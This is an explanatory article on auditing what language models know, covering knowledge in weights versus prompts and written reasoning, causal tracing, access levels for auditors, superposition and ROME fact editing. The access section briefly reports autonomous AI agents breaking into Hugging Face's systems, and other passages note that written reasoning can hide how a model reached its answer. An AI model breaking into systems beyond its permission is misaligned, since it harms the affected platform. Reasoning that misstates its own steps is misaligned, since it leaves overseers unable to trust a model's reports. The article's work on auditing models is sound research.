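# Auditing what a language model knows: knowledge in the weights, visible inputs and written reasoning

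## Three places an answer can come from

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its answer to a factual question can come from knowledge that training stored in its internal numbers, called weights, from text that the user or other software gave it, or from reasoning that it writes out first. People can read the text and the reasoning, but they can't read the weights in the same way. This makes it harder to audit a model, that is, to establish from outside what it knows or where one of its answers came from.

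*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) used a close variant of the question "What is the capital of the country containing the Kharga Oasis?" in its experiments. The answer depends on two facts, that the oasis lies in Egypt and that the capital of Egypt is Cairo. Neither Egypt nor Cairo appears in the question, so a correct answer needs information from somewhere else.

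### How a model computes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare name like Kharga usually takes several. In the standard description, given in *Failure by Interference* (2025), the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then either picks the most probable one or draws one at random. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

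The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every question. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes an input, so they differ between a question about Kharga and one about the Eiffel Tower.

Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each have the same two components. The model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand activations, at every token position, and each layer adjusts all of these vectors.

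The first component is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of several units, or heads, working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vectors by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value for every position. It then compares queries with keys:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query or key, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. A position receives the values of other positions in proportion to these shares. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a head at one position as taking input from that position and earlier ones, never from later ones. In the running example, the model has to produce the answer at the end of the question, but the name Kharga appears several tokens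 earlier, and attention is the only component that can carry information from the name to the end of the question.

The second component is the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$ into a much longer one, the function $\sigma$ transforms each entry (the original transformer set all negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the length of $h$. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and most research on how models recall facts starts with them.

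Neither component replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

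After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since the total is a sum, a researcher can separate it into its terms and ask how much a given head or feed-forward layer added to the score for "Cairo".

### From memory, from a document, with the steps written out

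Suppose first that the model receives only the question, has to answer at once, and prints "Cairo". A reader can inspect only the question and that one word. The answer rests on parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2026) defines in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* as the knowledge a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights.

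The printed word also doesn't show how the model reached the answer. The model may have retrieved Egypt, which researchers call the bridge entity, and then the capital of Egypt. Or the weights may encode the combined relation, linking the landmark directly to the capital. It is generally unclear which of these happens, according to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) that a model may also have seen the first and last names of such a chain together in training. If enough web pages about Kharga mention Cairo, the model can link the two names without using Egypt at all.

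Models do worse on such questions than their knowledge of single facts would suggest, though they are improving. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked for immediate answers to questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46%, or 60% with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There was still a small chance that the model had reasoned and the service had not returned the reasoning, so an outside auditor who sees no written steps cannot be sure that there were none.

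Now suppose that the prompt also contains a short document: "The Kharga Oasis lies in Egypt. The capital of Egypt is Cairo." The model can draw on contextual knowledge, which is information in the prompt. Many products supply it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches passages and places them before the question. The reader can inspect the document, check it against an atlas and confirm that it supports the answer.

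In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of chained question to open models with written reasoning switched off, and found a large difference in reliability. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of two-step questions when the facts had to come from memory, even though the researchers had checked that each model knew every single fact. All three answered 100% when the facts were in the prompt. For the prompt test, the researchers gave every entity an invented name to keep memory out, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. When they kept the real names in a further test, accuracy on the longest chains, of six steps, rose to 36–71%, compared with 4–29% from the prompt alone and 2–6% from memory alone. A model given a real document about a real oasis may well be using both the document and its memory, so the presence of the supporting sentence does not establish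 that the answer came from it.

An auditor can test for this by changing the document. If the document now gives Luxor as the capital of Egypt and the model answers "Luxor", the answer depended on the document. Researchers call a clash between a model's memory and its prompt a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that names London as the capital of France. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran the test on five recent models, placing one false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and the like. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answer and then saw the sentence, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models followed the false sentence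 between 6% and 71% of the time. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt used. The test also leaves open which source the model used in the ordinary case, where the document is true, because memory and document both give Cairo and either would have been enough.

In the third case the model has no document, but it writes out its steps before it answers: "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt. The capital of Egypt is Cairo. The answer is Cairo." This is called written reasoning, or chain of thought. The facts still come from the weights. But once the model has written "Egypt", the word is part of the input for every later token, so the second step can use it instead of relying on something held only in the activations. The reader can also check each step. If the model had placed the oasis in Sudan, the reader would see where it went wrong.

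### Ablation, patching and steering

Reading and rewording prompts reveals only part of where an answer comes from. Researchers with access to a model's internals also change its activations during a run and see how this affects the answer. Three interventions of this kind are common in the literature.

Ablation switches something off. The researcher sets the activations of some component to zero, or to their average value, and runs the Kharga question again. Barez and colleagues express the effect of a set of components $S$ as a difference:

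$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the question, $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement activations, and $M$ some measure of the output, for instance the score for "Cairo" minus the score for "Khartoum". A large drop may mean that the answer depended on those components or that the researcher damaged the model more generally, so a careful researcher checks that the model still answers other questions correctly. A small drop is harder to interpret, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and one component can make up for the loss of another. Ablation also works on the input, where it means deleting a sentence from the document.

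Patching copies activations from one run into another. Elhelo and colleagues run the model on the intact question and save the activations of the components under study. They then replace the subject's name with meaningless placeholder tokens and run the model again with the saved activations inserted. If the model again answers "Cairo", those activations carried enough information to restore the answer. The researchers caution that the activations may still not hold the whole fact, since other parts of the model can contribute in ways the experiment misses.

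Steering adds a vector to the model's activations. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over many prompts about Egyptian landmarks and subtracts the average over prompts about French ones to get a direction $v$. When the model is then asked about the Eiffel Tower, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answer shifts from Paris to Cairo, the direction influences which country the model treats as relevant. Barez and colleagues count this only as evidence of causal influence, because the added vector may disturb several things at once and produce the expected answer through an unintended mechanism.

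### Four levels of access

All three interventions require access to a model's internals, which most auditors do not have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the usual terms. Black-box access lets auditors query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access extends to the inner workings, such as weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, documentation and data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a finer scale in which each level includes the ones below it, with output probabilities placed between the bare output and the activations. For studying where an answer comes from, it makes sense to distinguish four levels.

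An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can vary the text and check whether the answer changes. The auditor can reword the question or make it multiple choice and see whether the model still answers "Cairo", or alter a document and see whether the answer changes to match. If the interface accepts a partly written reply, the auditor can also change Egypt to Sudan in the written steps and see whether the model goes on to answer "Khartoum".

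Output probabilities show shifts that aren't visible in the printed answer. For example, altering a document might halve the probability of "Cairo" but leave it the most likely answer. The auditor can also measure the probability the model assigns to a passage, token by token, and test whether it is higher than expected for text that was not in the training data. Statistical tests of this kind are called membership inference.

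An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can study how it produces an answer. For example, the auditor can test whether the activations represent Egypt halfway through the computation, even though the word never appears in the text, and whether removing that representation changes the answer. With the weights of two models, the auditor can also investigate whether someone made one from the other.

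The fourth level adds the training data. White-box access typically excludes it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, so it needs its own level. With the training data, an auditor can investigate how the knowledge got into the model by checking which documents mention the Kharga Oasis, whether "Kharga" and "Cairo" occur together often enough for the model to learn a shortcut, and whether a sentence in the output matches one in the corpus. Anyone can run these checks for Pythia, a family of research models trained on a public collection of text. For commercial models, the broadest access described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines full access to activations with a detailed breakdown of the datasets. That would give auditors much more than they get now, but it wouldn't let them search the training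 text for a particular sentence.

In practice, auditors mostly get the lowest level of access on this scale, and sometimes less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators of leading commercial systems rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or the chain of thought, so an auditor with only outputs may see the final answer and none of the steps. Companies resist giving more access, citing trade secrecy and privacy. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

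### Readable steps, unreadable weights

Even with more access, the main difficulty would remain, because a written step may not be what produced the answer. The model that writes "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" may have been going to answer "Cairo" anyway, through a direct link between "Kharga Oasis" and "Cairo". The sentence about Egypt would then be true and relevant but have no effect on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which models made a mistake in a written step but still reached the right answer, which means that some of the reasoning was not written down.

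The weights, by contrast, always produce the answer together with the input, and an auditor who has them has everything the model learned about Kharga. But they are billions of unlabeled numbers. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so the auditor has no reason to expect one that stands only for Egypt. To get from the numbers to a statement such as "this model stores the location of the oasis", the auditor needs a method of interpretation, and that method can be wrong.

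## How facts are stored in the weights and recalled

An auditor who has the weights needs some idea of how facts are stored in them. In the most influential proposal, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) argued that each feed-forward layer works like a memory made of keys and values. Much of the later research on factual recall builds on this idea or corrects it.

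### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The proposal is a way of reading the feed-forward formula. Leaving out the bias terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token position. Each row $k_i$ of the first matrix is a key, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the input matches it. The function $f$ sets negative matches to zero, and the result is the coefficient for the corresponding value $v_i$, a row of the second matrix. The layer multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds the sum to the residual stream. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.) If the vector at the end of "Kharga Oasis" matched a key for places in Egypt, and the value for that key raised the score of "Egypt", the pair would store a link between those places and the country.

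Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model to find out what real keys respond to. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In general, keys in the lower layers responded to surface features such as a shared last word, and those in the upper layers to topics.

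The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers this happened up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but leaves most values unexplained. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory. So even in the original account, a layer's output is a blend of hundreds of memories.

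Treating parts of a transformer as key-value memories is still a useful way to interpret models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these built-in memories with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts, and finds the two similarly interpretable.

### Causal tracing

A key that responds to Egyptian places might still play no part when the model answers a question about Egypt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a test for this called causal tracing. It is a form of patching, and it goes as follows:

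1. In the clean run, the researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations. The model should answer "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position. The rest of the computation continues without interference.
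4. They measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ in the run with activation $h$ restored, the two quantities of interest are

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Meng and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual statements. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the prompt's final token also had strong effects, as expected, because the model is about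 to output the answer there.

This led them to propose that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then tested this by writing new facts into a single layer.

Restoring the vector at layer 15 brings back everything that the first fifteen layers computed about the subject. The trace therefore shows an auditor that the information is present at that point, but not which weights supplied it.

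### The recall sequence

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves through a model as it recalls a fact. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continues with "Apple". They identified three successive steps by blocking attention between chosen positions or canceling the output of chosen layers.

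The early and middle layers first add information about the subject at the last token of its name. The researchers converted the vector at this position into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared among the distinctive words of Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Canceling the early feed-forward layers cut the share by about 88%, while canceling attention cut it by less than 30%. In a prompt like the one about Beats Music, the subject comes before the relation, and attention can use only the current and earlier tokens. The model therefore collects these properties before it has any information about which one is needed to complete the prompt.

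Next, information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the final position. Blocking attention from the final position to the words outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%, and this effect occurred at later layers.

Attention then extracts the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer made an update whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was doing more than copying. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose weights already linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Some factual associations therefore appear to be stored in the attention weights, which the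 key-value account had left out. These measurements rely on converting intermediate vectors into vocabulary tokens, which Geva and colleagues describe as an approximation, especially in early layers.

### What later work has revised

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this picture canonical, but notes that later studies have found several mechanisms whose contributions add up. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes one in which some attention heads depend mostly on the relation and little on the subject. Given a question about a capital city, such a head would raise the scores of many capitals, whatever the country. This explains why wrong answers of the right type appear among a model's top candidates. It also means that a high score for "Cairo" is partly a response to the word "capital". Preliminary results in the same study suggest that these heads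 depend more on the subject in larger models.

Recalling facts that change over time also involves more than one route. For a prompt such as "In 2010, the president of France was", the model has to select one of several people who have held the office. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied such prompts in four open models. On one route, the year changes the vector at the subject's last token, and attention then reads the answer from there. On the other, information about the year goes directly to the final position, where feed-forward layers use it to make the right person a more likely answer. Most queries used both routes.

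Whether feed-forward layers dominate seems to depend on the model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the earlier pattern, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects were in the earliest attention layers. In a second test, however, cutting those attention layers out of the restored run hardly reduced the recovery. The researchers concluded that this test did not suppress attention enough, and a third test, which set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, again pointed to attention. It is still unclear whether the facts are stored in those layers, because early attention also gathers the separate tokens of a name into one vector, and disrupting that would harm recall wherever the facts are stored.

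*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found "entity cells", individual neurons tied to particular people or things, in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing one made the model lose facts about that entity. For facts the model knew, activating a single neuron was mostly enough to bring them back. The signal was weaker and less consistent in other model families.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers have to process the name "Angela Merkel" for a model to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They passed the vectors for the name through only a few layers and filled in the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B needed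 several layers for most facts, rather than a single location, and there were often gaps between those layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally used.

The results are compatible if an early neuron identifies the entity and many later layers supply its properties. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes these neurons as access points. Hochman and colleagues point out that a layer may be necessary because it converts information into a usable form, even if it stores none of the fact. The spare routes are a more serious difficulty for an auditor because they can hide the effect of an ablation.

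Whether a model can recall a fact also depends on the format of the question. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. They tested whether a fact the model could state in one format was also available in other formats it had mastered, such as multiple choice. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it was not available by the expected point, and for a 32-billion-parameter model the figure was 50.3%. A model that kept one copy of each fact for all purposes should not show these gaps. They then searched finished models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, for facts about countries' official languages, removing such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29–89%, while accuracy on other facts and formats changed by at most 8%. An auditor who asks only multiple-choice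 questions is therefore testing just part of what the model has stored.

### The reversal curse

The direction of a question can affect recall as much as its format. The best-known case is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024 and Elhelo and colleagues mention. A model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". For example, a model that learns about an invented person only from sentences of the form "Mira Tolland is the mayor of Harnley" may complete that sentence correctly but fail to complete "The mayor of Harnley is".

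A database with one row for Mira Tolland could answer both questions, but a key-value memory works in one direction. Meng and colleagues model the second feed-forward matrix $W$ as an associative memory in which $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for each stored pair. In the simplest version, where the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other,

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad Wk_j = v_j$$

The key for Mira Tolland retrieves the property of being mayor of Harnley. Going from the property back to the person would require multiplying by the transposed matrix $W^\top$, which the model never does when it runs. The model instead needs a second association, with the office as the key, and training on sentences that name the person before the office does little to create one.

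This explanation fits the failure but doesn't prove that real models store facts this way, since the reversal curse is a finding about their answers. A wrong answer to "Who is the mayor of Harnley?" shows only that the model could not retrieve the name from that question. The weights may still store the association in the other direction. The problem is harder to notice with well-known facts because the training text usually states them in both directions.

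### How much the weights can hold

Researchers have also measured how much information fits into the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, all drawn at random except the last, which followed from the employer. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, the information per person, leaving aside the name, is

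$$\log_2(67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263 \times 2) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

They then calculated the minimum number of bits a model must hold to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did, and divided that by the number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across many model sizes and shapes. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to this figure, which is further evidence that attention weights can store facts.

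The figure applies under good conditions. Each fact had to occur about 1,000 times in training, and with 100 occurrences the capacity fell to 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless and the useful facts occurred 100 times, the capacity for those facts dropped by a factor of 20. Adding a marker at the start of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher number, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such a sequence better than chance only if it has memorized some of it. The amount memorized is the number of bits the model saves when it is used to compress the sequence:

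$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = H(x) - \left(-\log_2 p(x)\right)$$

$H(x)$ is the information in the sequence and $p(x)$ is the probability the trained model gives it. If a sequence contains 1,000 random bits and the model gives it a probability of $2^{-300}$, the model has memorized 700 bits. As the researchers added data, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. The models in their table of capacities are small, with at most 6.9 million parameters.

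The two studies measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can recall in answer to a question after seeing them in many different wordings, and they do not count memory of the wording itself. Morris and colleagues count any information about particular sequences, whether or not a question could elicit it. For ordinary text, they subtract whatever a larger reference model can also predict, to separate memory of a passage from general knowledge of the language. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, treats the second figure as a refinement of the first and combines them into a range of 2–4 bits. The range is convenient as a rough guide, but its two ends refer to different quantities.

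The difference is clearer for a model of a definite size. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. If both ratios hold at this size:

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 1.6 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} = 2 \text{ GB of facts}$$

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ GB of memorized sequences}$$

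The first amount would cover the attributes of about 336 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. The second comes to roughly 0.002 bits per token of training text, so the model can't have stored most of that text word for word, although it may have memorized some passages in full, including parts of books. Both amounts are estimates of what the same weights can store, so adding them together would be wrong.

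Neither figure shows which facts a given model has kept. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) studied recall of scholarly references in 16 models from four families. Model size and the topic's frequency in the training data accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall. Small models made up references in a standard format on rare topics, and recall on common topics leveled off near its maximum. Larger models mainly extended recall to less-cited work. An auditor can therefore reasonably estimate what a model knows about a subject before looking inside it, but about 40% of the variation remains unexplained.

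### Superposition

*Predictable Confabulations* bases its formula on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the model keeps track of, such as "is in Egypt" or "is a desert". A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features, with some interference between them.

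A small example shows how this works. Take a plane, which has two dimensions, and place three features in it as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. Write them as $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. To read a feature, the model takes the product of its arrow with the current vector. When only $f_1$ is active, the readings are

$$f_1 \cdot f_1 = 1, \qquad f_2 \cdot f_1 = f_3 \cdot f_1 = -0.5$$

A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings, so the model can store three features in two dimensions without error when only one is active. When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement works as long as few features are active at the same time, which is plausible for language, since a given feature, such as one for oases, is irrelevant to most sentences.

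*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used small artificial models to explain why single neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated concepts. In the 2020 key-value study, the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, which is consistent with this behavior.

An auditor would need to know what each row and column stands for to read the weights as a table. Under superposition, a row contributes to many features, and each feature is spread over many rows. Some directions do have a meaning, but they are not labelled, and we don't know how many there are. An auditor who deletes a row to remove one fact will probably disturb other facts that depend on the same row.

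### Taking the weights apart

Most attempts to find the meaningful directions start from the activations. A newer line of work decomposes the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece of the matrix reads one direction of the input, $v_c$, and writes one direction of the output, $u_c$. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token, and training keeps the number of needed pieces small.

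But many sums give the same matrix, and most of them are meaningless. For example, one could invent a separate piece for every training example and reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without learning anything about how it works. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is switched off. Training includes an adversarial search for the combination that changes the output most.

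The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million lie outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition produced around 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed about 205 per token. Many pieces had a recognizable role. By editing one by hand, they changed how the model predicts emoticons.

The reconstruction is still rough. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. When the adversary had 320 steps to search instead of 20, it found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that changed the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only gendered pronouns and closing brackets in detail, so their study provides little evidence about how factual knowledge is stored.

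Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied decomposition to larger models by tying each piece to a feature in the activations and checking the result at the matrix itself instead of at the model's final output. They decomposed one matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen-3-8B. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that did not, then asked it to pick the odd one out. On the Qwen matrix it was right 57% of the time, compared with 22% when the pieces came from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement about switching off unneeded pieces, because it did not consistently help their scores. Their pieces may be easier to interpret but give a less reliable account of how the model computes.

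The largest model they decomposed in full was GPT-2 small, with 72 matrices and 442,368 pieces. In its seventh layer, they found a piece that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox and feeds into another that responds to news in general. This association between topics is much less specific than a stored fact such as the location of the Kharga Oasis.

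## What editing and erasing show about where a fact is stored

An auditor who thinks they have found where a model stores a fact can test this by changing the weights there. If one feed-forward layer stores the location of the Space Needle, rewriting that layer should change the model's answer however the question is worded, without changing any other answer. An edit that works for only one wording has missed part of the fact, and it has changed too much if the model also gives new locations for other Seattle landmarks.

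### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues applied this test to their own causal tracing results. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses their model of the second feed-forward matrix $W$ as an associative memory, where $Wk$ is the value for the key $k$. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ with as little disturbance to the other pairs as possible, ROME replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

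The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the researchers want and the one the layer gives now. The matrix $C$, which they estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives. The update is called "rank one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts. They average the neuron activations at the last token of the name to get the key $k_*$.
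2. They search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays a tower.
3. They apply the formula to one layer.

A small example shows why the formula needs $C$. Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and the value $(1, 0)$ stands for Seattle and $(0, 1)$ for Paris. The layer holds two landmarks, both in Seattle:

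$$k_{\text{Needle}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_{\text{Market}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The simplest update would multiply the desired change, $(-1, 1)$, by the Needle's own key. That moves the Needle to Paris, but the two keys overlap, so the market receives 0.6 of the change and ends up at $(0.4, 0.6)$, closer to Paris than to Seattle. With $C$ computed from these two keys, $C^{-1}k_{\text{Needle}}$ is $(1, -0.75)$. Its product with the Needle's key is 1 and its product with the market's key is 0. The new matrix is

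$$\hat{W} = W + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1.25\\ 1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

In this simplified example, the edited layer returns Paris for the Space Needle and still returns Seattle for the market. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total change to the other subjects small.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it rated the true answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary further training on the new statement did just as well on the edited prompt but lowered the rate for similar subjects to 40.4%. When the researchers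 changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit.

The edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that those layers store the facts. But an edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so even a successful edit does not change the fact everywhere.

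ROME edits also leave traces that an auditor can look for. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the rank-one form of the update. It uses the edited matrix to identify the relation in the edited fact, such as a person's profession.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the probability $p$ of the new, false answer:

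$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

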